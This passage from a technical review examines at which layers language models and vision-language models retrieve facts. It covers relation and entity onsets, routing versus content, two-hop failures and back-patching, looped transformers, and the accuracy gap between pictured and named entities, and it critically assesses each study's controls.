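At the main threshold, the relation onset comes 10 to 16 layers before the entity onset, or 31 to 44 percent of the model's depth. These figures are differences in layer number, not counts of "tested layers" as Agarwal calls them, so the gap spans only five to eight measurements. The order held for every model at all four thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, but the size of the gap is much less certain. In Llama 3.2 3B, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the relation onset from layer 6 to layer 14, while the entity onset stays at 18. The relation gains influence gradually and the entity abruptly, so the estimate of a third of the network or more depends heavily on the threshold.

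A control experiment supports the separation. Agarwal took the donor state from "The official language of Japan is" and inserted it into the question about the capital of France. At each model's best layer, the model answered "French" or its equivalent in 79 to 86 percent of cases, and gave the donor's own answer, such as "Japanese", in at most 11 percent. So in the middle layers, the last position mostly specifies the kind of answer to give, and the country still comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

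Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a different method, the tuned lens, to follow correct answers through the layers. In Llama 3 8B, one-token answers first ranked top at around layer 20, the same layer as Agarwal's entity onset. The first token of a longer answer first ranked top at about layer 25. Comparisons of timing between two questions should therefore use answers with the same number of tokens.

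Agarwal also patched the country's position. In the early and middle layers, replacing France's state with Japan's there changed the answer 90 to 100 percent of the time, while patching the last position changed it about 2.4 percent of the time. In the late layers, patching the country's position worked 2 to 4 percent of the time, and patching the last position worked 88 to 97 percent of the time. Agarwal concludes that the delay is in moving the entity information, not in obtaining it.

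The early successes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Swapping the country's state in the first layers is almost the same as rewriting the prompt, so it shows that the model has the country available, but not that it has looked up the capital. The late failures are more informative because they show when the country's own position stops mattering. In Llama 3 8B, changing the country there has little effect after about layer 20 to 22, since the last position has already received the relevant information. Attention knockout also suggests that the last position reads this information in a limited range of layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that blocking the last position's attention to the subject and relation words in layers 10 to 20 caused large drops in performance.

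### Carrying the answer or steering toward it

When a model is asked "Which continent is Kenya located in?", replacing a whole hidden state can change the answer for two reasons. The new state may already contain "Asia", or it may lead later layers to retrieve the continent of a different country. Wei and colleagues call the first kind of information "content" and the second "routing", and they tried to separate them with questions like this one.

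They first averaged the last position's states for six countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe. The differences between the three continent averages define a two-dimensional space, which serves as their measure of content. Let P be the projection onto that space. For a pair of countries, the routing direction is what remains of the difference between their states after removing the content:

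d = (I − P)(h_Kenya − h_China)

Wei and colleagues also removed a direction associated with choosing between records supplied in the prompt, then scaled the result to length 1 to get r. If b is the midpoint between the two countries' states, the amount of routing in a state h is α = r · (h − b). Subtracting αr from h deletes the routing, and subtracting 2αr reverses it, so it points to China instead of Kenya. They compared each change with eight random changes of the same length.

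In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, events at the last position came in this order:

- From layer 1, the routing direction showed which of the two countries the question was about.
- From layer 21, routing grew stronger relative to the whole state. At that layer, the content favored the correct continent for only 69.8 percent of the questions.
- From layer 27, removing the content damaged the answer more than random changes did.
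- At layers 28 to 32, reversing the routing altered the content that the model had formed by the last layer.
- At layer 33, the content favored the correct continent for every question.

Routing and content therefore overlap in time. The model does not finish one before starting the other.

There is some evidence that routing steers retrieval, but it is limited. At layer 32, reversing the routing component changed 15 of 96 answers to the other country's continent, and deleting it changed none. Replacing the entire state changed all 96. In the test Wei and colleagues had specified in advance, the effect of deletion on later content was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Routing can redirect the computation, but these results do not show that the model needs this component to form the fact.

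The content measure captures more than a preference for one output word. A change that moved answers from "Africa" toward "Asia" also moved "African" toward "Asian" in all three models tested, without refitting. The change rarely worked when the prompt assigned made-up code words to the continents, with only 1 of 11 usable sets of codes passing.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) demonstrates a steering state more cleanly. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the capitals of invented countries, written only as statements. The model then completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly but always failed on the list entry "- Capital of X:". Copying the last position's state at layer 4 from the first prompt into the second raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent. A state taken from a question about a different country worked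 nearly as well, at 95.1 percent, so the copied state could not have been supplying the capital. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The failure is in cueing rather than timing, because the repair copies a state into the same layer and makes nothing available sooner.

### How long a fact stays usable

Agarwal's results and those of Wei and colleagues roughly agree on when the last position comes to hold a particular answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, Agarwal's entity onset is layer 32, the layer at which Wei and colleagues could change every answer by replacing the whole state. They detected an effect of content from layer 27, five layers earlier. Similarly, in Llama 3.2 3B, content matters from layer 14 on questions that list two countries and ask about one, while the entity onset is layer 18. This order makes sense because a small loss of confidence in the right answer is easier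 to produce than a complete change of answer.

Hochman and colleagues seem to put recall much earlier, at around layers 5 to 8, but they measured when the name needs no more processing. The other two studies measured when the last position can determine the answer. The model's internal state at "Kenya" can be ready long before information about the continent reaches the end of the prompt.

It is still unclear where the model looks up the continent. It may retrieve "Africa" at the word "Kenya" and later copy it to the last position, or it may retrieve "Africa" at the last position from the weights of later layers. The reversal experiment somewhat favors the second possibility. When the prompt names only Kenya and the answer changes to "Asia", the model cannot have read that answer from Kenya's state. However, few answers changed, and the routing direction may contain traces of "Asia" that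 a two-dimensional measure of content missed.

The studies also differ on whether events happen in the same order across models. Agarwal found that the relation appeared before the entity in all four models, whereas Wei and colleagues found no order of routing and content that held across the models they tested. These results don't directly conflict, because every question in Wei and colleagues' main experiments asks for a continent, so the relation never changes, and their routing direction concerns which country the question is about.

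Together, the results suggest a range of layers in which a model can fetch and use a fact. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has typically identified the named entity by about layer 5, and the last position stops depending on the name at about layer 20 to 22. These figures come from two closely related versions of the model and from different prompts, so the range of about 15 layers is only a rough estimate. If the model identifies an entity after layer 22, it is probably too late for this kind of lookup.

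The timing within the interval is somewhat flexible. Hochman and colleagues repeated their search for necessary layers but allowed the processing of the name to finish anywhere in the network. They found a different working path for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. On average, these backup paths ended at layer 13.93 in Llama and layer 18.06 in Qwen, far later than the main paths. The search skips as many layers as it can at each step, so it comes close to simulating a case where the model finishes processing the name late.

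The backup paths were also longer, averaging 9.47 steps in Llama compared with 5.91 for the main paths, so a backup path that starts late needs more of the remaining layers. The experiment shows only that the model can use these paths when forced to. Hochman and colleagues do not establish whether it uses them in an ordinary forward pass, and suggest that they may be leftovers from training.

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing strictly from left to right, provide similar evidence. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any single MLP layer had an effect of at most about 0.03, while restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781. Missing one layer that normally contributes to a fact is therefore weak evidence of a timing failure. The evidence is stronger when the entity becomes available with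 too few layers left for even a backup path, or after the last position has stopped reading from it.

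## Two-step questions whose first step finishes too late

Looking up one fact takes many of a model's layers, so a question that needs two lookups in one forward pass leaves less room for delay. Biran and colleagues proposed that models fail on two-hop questions when the first lookup finishes too late for the second. Much later research on timing builds on this hypothesis and on back-patching, the method they introduced to test it.

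### Ruling out shortcuts and missing facts

A model can get a two-hop question right without taking either step. It might answer "Yoko Ono" because she is the best-known spouse of any performer, or because her name often appears near the word "Imagine". To screen out both shortcuts, Biran and colleagues tested each model on shortened prompts. They would drop this question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". The screening removed 10 to 14 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

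They then compared two sets of questions for each model. In the first set, the model answered both the first hop and the full question correctly. In the second, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full question wrong, which is the failure the hypothesis is meant to explain.

The filters can't catch every shortcut. For example, a model may have read a sentence that calls Yoko Ono the wife of the man who sang "Imagine", and recall it only when given the whole prompt. A stricter filter would drop any question whose subject and answer may have appeared together in the training data. These shortcuts could also distort the comparison between the two sets, because they let the model answer without first identifying Lennon.

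### When the bridge and the answer appear

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could decode Lennon from the hidden state at "Imagine", and the first at which they could decode Ono from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table gives the average layer for each.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Answer, right answers | Answer, wrong answers |
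|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

LLaMA 3 8B fits the hypothesis best. Its bridge entity appeared three layers later when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The delay was smaller in LLaMA 3 70B and Pythia 12B and negligible in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

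Even in LLaMA 3 8B, the average layer at which the bridge entity emerges, 11.9, is probably early enough for the second step. In the single-fact experiments, Llama models of this size kept reading from the name until about layer 20 to 22, and an entity can be usable before Patchscopes detects it. The hypothesis therefore depends on cases where the bridge entity emerges much later than average, and the table doesn't show how many there are.

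The averages also cover only the cases where Patchscopes found the bridge entity, which at "Imagine" was 41 to 78 percent of them. The two sets may also contain different mixes of bridge entities, since the researchers sampled up to 100 questions per entity type for the right answers and up to 50 for the wrong ones. If models identify musicians faster than companies, for example, a different mix would shift the average even if timing had no effect on accuracy.

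Biran and colleagues also estimated when information first passed from "Imagine" to the last position. In LLaMA 3 8B, this happened at layer 10.2 for right answers, shortly after the bridge had appeared. For wrong answers, it happened at layer 7.5, more than four layers before the bridge appeared. Taken at face value, this means the last position received information from the "Imagine" position before the "Imagine" position represented Lennon. In five of the six models, the information passed earlier for wrong answers than for right ones.

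However, their test was easier to pass for wrong answers. Blocking attention from the last position to "Imagine" only had to change the generated text in some way when the answer was wrong, but had to stop the model from giving the right answer when it was right. The looser criterion would tend to detect a transfer at earlier layers, which may explain some of the difference.

One result in the same data is evidence against a late bridge. Patchscopes decoded the correct answer from the last position in 33 to 65 percent of the failures. In LLaMA 3 8B, the figure was 40 percent, and the answer first appeared at layer 17.2 of 32 on average. If the state already held "Ono" with almost half the layers left, the model had identified the bridge in time and something else outweighed the answer. But Patchscopes can add information of its own, so the state may have held only "spouse of Lennon".

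### Back-patching

Back-patching gives a late result a second chance to go through the earlier layers. For the "Imagine" question, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. Run the same prompt again, but after an earlier layer, such as layer 5, replace the state at "Imagine" with the saved one.
3. Let the forward pass continue. Layers 6 to 15 now work on a state that has already been through them once.
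4. Check whether the model answers "Yoko Ono".

Biran and colleagues tried this with different pairs of layers, separately at "Imagine" and at the last token of the prompt. They counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair produced the correct answer. The next paragraphs explain how the last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Model | Possible pairs | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at the last token | Success rate per patch that would be enough |
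|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41.0% | 42.5% | 0.11% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32.4% | 36.1% | 0.06% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 38.8% | 47.2% | 0.13% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57.3% | 57.8% | 0.03% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66.3% | 56.4% | 0.22% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.16% |

The repair rates of 32 to 66 percent look like strong support for the hypothesis, but each question had hundreds of chances to succeed. A model with L layers has n = L(L − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. If each patch had a probability p of producing the right answer by accident, and the patches were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

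P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 32 layers, n is 496, and a p of just 0.1 percent gives 39 percent. The last column of the table shows the p that would produce the higher of each model's two repair rates. Accidental successes at this level are plausible. The model has stored the name of Lennon's spouse, so "Yoko Ono" may already be a close second, and any disturbance could move it into first place.

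The calculation doesn't show that the repairs were accidents. Patches between neighboring layers insert nearly the same state, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and 496 pairs amount to far fewer independent attempts. A constant accident rate also fits the models' results poorly. If each patch had a 0.1 percent chance of an accidental repair, LLaMA 3 70B should have reached 96 percent, because it has more than six times as many pairs as the 32-layer models.

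In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the last token mostly moved states from upper layers to lower layers, as the hypothesis predicts. At "Imagine", though, the most successful states came from lower layers. If the model failed because Lennon emerged late, the useful states should have come from later layers. This result fits better with the idea that the model benefits from running its early layers twice, whether or not the bridge emerged late.

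The missing control is to repeat the whole search with other content. For each failed question, an experimenter could insert random vectors of the same length, or states from an unrelated question, at all the same pairs of layers, then compare the share of questions with at least one success. If unrelated content repaired 40 percent of the failures in LLaMA 3 8B, back-patching would provide almost no evidence about timing. If it repaired 5 percent, most of the effect would depend on what the copied state contains.

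Choosing one pair of layers on half the questions and testing it on the other half would remove the selection problem and show how many right answers that patch makes wrong. Biran and colleagues report that all the right answers stayed right after back-patching, but their criterion requires only that at least one pair of layers keep each answer right. They acknowledge that the method is not yet practical, because only some pairs work and there is no way to choose them in advance.

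Neither control would distinguish the effect of a late bridge from a general benefit of extra computation. To do that, an experimenter could compare states saved just before Lennon appears with states saved just after. If the problem is that Lennon arrives too late, only the later states should help. In models that take images, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) addresses the same concern by back-patching equivalent text prompts.

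*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) includes a version of the random-vector control, for patches on school mathematics problems in LLaMA 3.1 8B. It replaces a copied state h with a noisier one of the same length:

h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is the original direction, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and α runs from 1 (the original state) to 0 (a fully random direction). Among about 65,000 patches that had worked with the original state, 20.7 percent still worked with a random direction, so most of them depended on the original state's content. The experiment left out patches that had originally failed, since noise could make some of them succeed by chance. Readers need that chance rate to interpret the 32 to 66 percent for two-hop questions.

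### Inserting the bridge at a chosen layer

A more direct approach is to supply the bridge at different layers and see when it stops helping. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) did this with questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions that also lists the intermediate facts. The questions referred to a country by a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. The experiment replaced the hidden state at the description's last token with the model's own state for the correct country, taken from the sentence "This is about" followed by the country's name.

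Without help, the models answered 3 to 6 percent of these questions correctly. Inserting the country at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B, or layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3 8B, raised this to 20 to 26 percent. Naming the country in the question raised it to 22 to 34 percent, so the insertion achieved most of that gain. Inserting the country in late layers failed. Blocking attention to the bridge from layer 24 of 28 onward also left Qwen2.5 7B's answers intact, so the model was no longer using information from the bridge by then.

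This is better evidence for a deadline than back-patching, because the content is known and only the layer changes. It shows that a bridge can come too late to be useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary failures happen for this reason, since the experimenter chose the layer. That would require evidence that the bridge emerges after the deadline in the questions models get wrong and before it in the ones they get right.

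### When the answer appears before the bridge

The timing hypothesis assumes that models work through the hops in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops, using GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. For their main analysis, they kept only questions where the model correctly answered both the full question and each individual hop.

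On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer on average, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at the subject's position at layer 4.6, and the answer appeared at the last position at layer 10.1. On three-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.6, after the first bridge (4.1) but before the second (7.4). On four-hop questions, it appeared at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge (5.6). The three-hop and four-hop orders would be impossible if the model had to find each entity before looking up the next.

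The evidence is weaker for GPT-J. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at 5.4. Because averages can hide reversals in individual questions, Liu and colleagues also counted these for Llama 3 8B. Among questions where Patchscopes found both entities, the answer came before the first bridge in 37 percent of two-hop, 46 percent of three-hop and 70 percent of four-hop questions.

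These figures also have a selection problem. The first layer at which Patchscopes detects an entity is the earliest hit in a long series of attempts, so one chance match can make the entity appear many layers earlier. Liu and colleagues note that states from early layers often produce random text, which may happen to mention a common country or city. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge. This gap shrank to 0.2 layers when they discarded the 90 percent of outputs least similar to the question across the dataset, and to 0.8 layers with a different filter.

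The layer where the bridge is found also depends on the choice of questions. Using the same Patchscopes setup on two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues placed the bridge at layer 8.9 and Liu and colleagues placed it at layer 4.6. This 4.3-layer difference is larger than the three-layer delay Biran and colleagues found between right and wrong answers.

To explain the reversed order, Liu and colleagues propose that MLPs in the early layers recall many facts related to the words so far, all at once, and attention in the deeper layers then extracts the answer from them. Some of this recall builds up over successive layers at one position, as in the standard account, and some depends on the words that have accumulated by a later position. For example, "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" may together suggest Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt before the model has identified Lennon.

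They express this as a sum over different routes to the answer. Let e₀ be the entity in the prompt, e₁ to eₙ the results of the successive hops, and rᵢ the relation for hop i. Then:

P(eₙ) ≈ P(step by step) · ∏ P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) + P(direct) · P(eₙ | direct) + other routes

The first term represents the route that Biran and colleagues describe, and the second represents the prompt evoking the answer directly. Each extra hop multiplies the first term by another probability, which makes it easier for the direct route to dominate.

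Liu and colleagues tested whether the direct route affects the answer. They added noise to the subject, then copied single activations from that noisy run into an otherwise normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, changing early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than changing the subject's position did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, changing the last tokens had much less effect than changing the subject. So the early signal had little influence in Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest reversal of order. Its answer may have been readable in the early layers without contributing much to the output.

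On this account, models fail because they recall the later facts too weakly or because attention doesn't extract them, and lateness plays no special role. Back-patching helps because putting a deep state into an early layer makes the model more likely to recall the answer there. Liu and colleagues offer this as a reinterpretation and did not repeat the experiment.

An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by removing the information about Lennon from the copied state before inserting it. The repair should then fail if the model works step by step, but still succeed if the state merely strengthens a direct association with Ono.

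Liu and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, released in 2021 and 2024, and they say they lacked the computing resources to test larger ones. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they didn't screen out questions that a model can answer from part of the prompt, so some of the early answers may be ordinary shortcuts. Their theory allows for such shortcuts, but these are little evidence of how models handle questions that require every step.

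### A bridge that arrives in an unusable form

The first step can also finish in time but produce the intermediate answer in a form that the second step can't use. The first step produces Lennon as an output, but the model learned facts about Lennon from text in which his name was an input, and it may represent him differently in the two cases.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested this in models trained on a simple two-hop task. It replaced the bridge token with the hidden states that the first hop produced. For combinations of facts unlike those in training, the second hop failed completely whichever layer the states came from, so moving the result to an earlier layer would not have solved the problem. Adding training examples in which the model only had to repeat the bridge entity encouraged it to connect these hidden states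 with the token, and two-hop reasoning recovered.

Looped transformers let researchers study form separately from timing. These models run the same block of layers several times, so a bridge that emerges at the end of the first loop can still reach every layer in the second. Looping thus builds in much of what back-patching does by hand. If timing were the only obstacle, looping should remove it.

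*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped models trained from scratch could combine stored facts in ways that are difficult for ordinary transformers, and could handle longer chains when they ran more loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looping improved multi-hop answers without increasing how much knowledge the models stored. We would expect these results if ordinary models store facts that they can't retrieve in time.

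*DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a looped model that learned all the single facts and could recall each of them within one loop. The bridge, which is the answer to the first step, was therefore available before the second loop began, but the model still made mistakes, especially on combinations outside its training data. The paper tries to fix this by bringing the bridge closer to the form of an input token.

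Other attempts to fix the order across layers have been less successful. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models still could not combine newly taught facts without written reasoning, even when the facts were forced into the right order across layers, although newly taught facts also pose other problems.

Some models may not have learned to combine two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. All the facts were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to retrieve anything from their weights. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, though the largest transformers showed the first signs of the ability. A small model that gets a two-hop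 question wrong may therefore not have learned to combine facts, even if it stores both of them.

### How well current models answer immediately

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested leading commercial models on questions they had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died.

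Greenblatt designed the questions to make shortcuts difficult. Each template has many possible answers and many possible intermediate results, so always guessing the most likely of either would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The two steps are unrelated enough that their combination is unlikely to appear in training data. He also avoided phrases that almost name the intermediate result. For example, "the 17th US president" appears so often with Andrew Johnson's name that asking for the 17th president's birthday is closer to a one-step question than a two-step one.

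When the question was followed by filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 percent. Without filler, Gemini scored 46 and 18 percent, and Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 percent. The older GPT-4 scored 9.7 and 3.9 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

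The Gemini results are somewhat less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning. He wrote the start of its reply, limited the length and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the score.

Missing facts explain very few of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on immediate answers, yet it got 99.7 percent of the single hops right and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason first. Most of its wrong immediate answers were therefore failures to access facts it knew, but accuracy alone can't show whether timing caused those failures.

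A comparison between two kinds of sums comes closer. Asked to add two facts, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. A model can look up both numbers in parallel. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3 percent and Gemini to 36.0 percent. The last step requires only a common fact, but the model can't start on it until it has the sum. (The harder questions left out facts about atomic numbers, so the two sets are not perfectly matched.)

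A shortage of remaining layers could explain this result, but so could the model computing the sum in a form suited to writing a number but not to looking up an element. The familiarity of the facts also matters. On a subset that Greenblatt considered better known, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 percent, although Gemini fell from 60 to 53 percent.

Models improved further during 2026. Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra was never worse than Sol. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

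Four of the prompts form a natural experiment because they differ only in how they describe a city. In each one, the model has to identify the city, recall which inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
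| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra can almost certainly name Einstein's birthplace, but its accuracy fell from 62 to 20 percent when "Ulm" was replaced with a description of the city as the place where Einstein was born. The rest of the question was unchanged, so the extra step of identifying the city is the most likely cause. The test was small and informal, and Subramani didn't check each fact separately or examine the model's internals.

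Subramani suggests that Astra may do better because it is a looped transformer, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. On this view, the number of times a model can return to those layers matters more than its total depth. Subramani estimates that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This explanation would fit the timing hypothesis well, but in September 2026 Raschka still treated the details of Astra's architecture as partly rumor, and Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. A fair test would compare looped and ordinary models with the same training data and total computation on two-step questions for which both models can recall each fact separately.

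## Facts about things the model is shown in a picture

A question about a picture can take two steps to answer when the same question in words takes one. If a model is shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country the glacier is in, it must recognize the glacier and then recall that Perito Moreno is in Argentina. The glacier is the bridge entity, and naming it in the question removes the first step.

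Many vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, combine an existing text model with an image encoder and an adapter. The adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors that the text model processes alongside words. Researchers can therefore ask the text model a question about something by name, and ask the vision-language model the same question about a picture of it. They can also ask the vision-language model what the picture shows and drop the original question if it answers incorrectly.

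### Accuracy with names and with pictures

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models this way. They generated 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia and tested each model until it had answered 1,000 questions whose subject it had named correctly. Eleven models did worse with pictures. The first three columns of numbers are for immediate answers, and the last two are for answers after written reasoning.

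| Model | Name (%) | Picture (%) | Difference (points) | Name, reasoning first (%) | Picture, reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | −18 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NEXT 8B | 41 | 24 | −17 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | −11 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | −16 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68 | 56 | −12 | 72 | 71 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | −5 | 45 | 48 |
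| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 | −5 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | −2 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49 | 53 | +4 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 71 | −4 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 63 | −3 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | −4 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 | 0 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 0 | 41 | 46 |

Venhoff and colleagues report relative losses, so their 43.9 percent for LLaVA-MORE is a loss of 18 percentage points. The last five models in the table learned from images and text together from the start and have no separate text model, so the same model answered both versions.

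Each row uses a different set of questions because each model recognized different things. As a result, Llama 3.1 8B, the text model behind both LLaVA-MORE and Llama 3.2 Vision, scored 41 percent on one set and 36 percent on the other. Differences of a few points are close to what chance could produce with 1,000 questions, but the LLaVA models' losses of 11 to 18 points are too large for chance to explain.

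### Evidence for a missing early lookup

To see how the models recall facts, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. They added noise to the vectors for the name or the image and estimated how much each sublayer contributed to the resulting change in the prediction. For one sublayer at one token position, the score is:

a = | Σ G(d) · (H_clean(d) − H_noisy(d)) |

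Here H is the sublayer's output, the sum is over its dimensions d, and G measures how strongly the gap between the clean and noisy predictions depends on H.

The text models relied on the two sites that Meng and colleagues found: early layers at the name and later layers at the last position. With pictures, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B also used both sites, but three LLaVA models used only the later one. This analysis covered 100 correct answers per model, so it shows that the LLaVA models can sometimes recall a fact without the early site, but not directly why they fail on other questions.

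In a second experiment, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layer at which information about the pictured object becomes available by training linear probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well from the start. The probes used the hidden states at the words of the question, so they show when the information reached those words. The hidden states at the image's positions may have represented the object earlier.

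In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) froze the hidden states at the image positions at their starting values until layer 20. One version of LLaVA-MORE could still name over 30 percent of the people and things it normally recognized, and another could name almost 50 percent. In these cases the image positions needed no further processing, though some of the recognition may have happened at later positions.

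If slow recognition caused the loss of accuracy, the loss should be smaller for entities that a model could identify from early image states. Accuracy on these entities fell by about 18 points when they were shown instead of named, compared with 15 to 17 points for the others. Their accuracy with pictures was 59 and 56 percent of their accuracy with names in the two versions, slightly better than the 55 and 50 percent for the others. Early recognition therefore made little difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the information may be present at the image positions but reach the question too late.

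A small study of PaliGemma 3B also suggests that the model uses image information late. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied image states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 of the model's 18 layers. This barely changed the model's predictions, although doing the same with text states changed them drastically. The image states had gone through little relevant processing between those layers, and attention to them rose only in the final layers.

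The third experiment by Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the missing early lookup causes wrong answers. For each of the three LLaVA models, they took 100 questions that it got wrong and the text model it was built from got right. They saved the outputs of the text model's early MLPs at the name and inserted them into the vision-language model. Since a picture has no position for the name, they inserted the outputs at the position they estimated would move the prediction furthest toward the text model's answer. This repaired 35 percent of the failures on average, while inserting the same outputs at a random position repaired 16 percent.

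The random insertions control for position but not for content. The text model's answer was also correct for every question in this sample, so the method used the right answer to choose positions, which may explain some of its 19-point advantage. A stronger control would insert outputs for an unrelated entity and choose the position in the same way. The experiment also started only from wrong answers, so it can't show how many right answers the insertion would make wrong.

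### What the poor result of back-patching means

Back-patching repaired only 13 percent of the same failures, slightly fewer than random insertion. This counts against the simplest timing account, in which the model forms a usable representation of the glacier, but too late. The rate is also far below those Biran and colleagues reported for text, but they counted a failure as repaired if back-patching worked at any pair of layers, whereas Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed block of layers per model.

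Their choice of layers makes the test fairly weak. In LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaVA-MORE, they copied the states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11, only five layers earlier, and some of those states may come from before the model had recognized the entity. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, they copied the states from layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23, which are above the early MLPs. Replacing a whole block also overwrites whatever its layers compute at the image positions. The copied states would then get new processing only from layer 12 in the two smaller models and layer 24 in the larger one, so the early MLPs would never process them.

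The copied states may also have been in the wrong form. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well features learned from text could describe image states. The match improved in later layers in Gemma models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which LLaVA-MORE is based on. If LLaVA-MORE behaves the same way, its later layers may have no text-like state to copy. Kravets and colleagues also trained an adapter that produced a match immediately, without changing the language model, but its effect on benchmark scores was mixed.

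Other results suggest that factual recall benefits unusually little from back-patching. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, the method closed an average of about 32 percent of the performance gap between images and text across five tasks. On factual recall, it added only 0.3 to 2.4 points, even with the best pair of layers for each model. The paper suggests that the model may need more processing at the question's positions to identify what is pictured.

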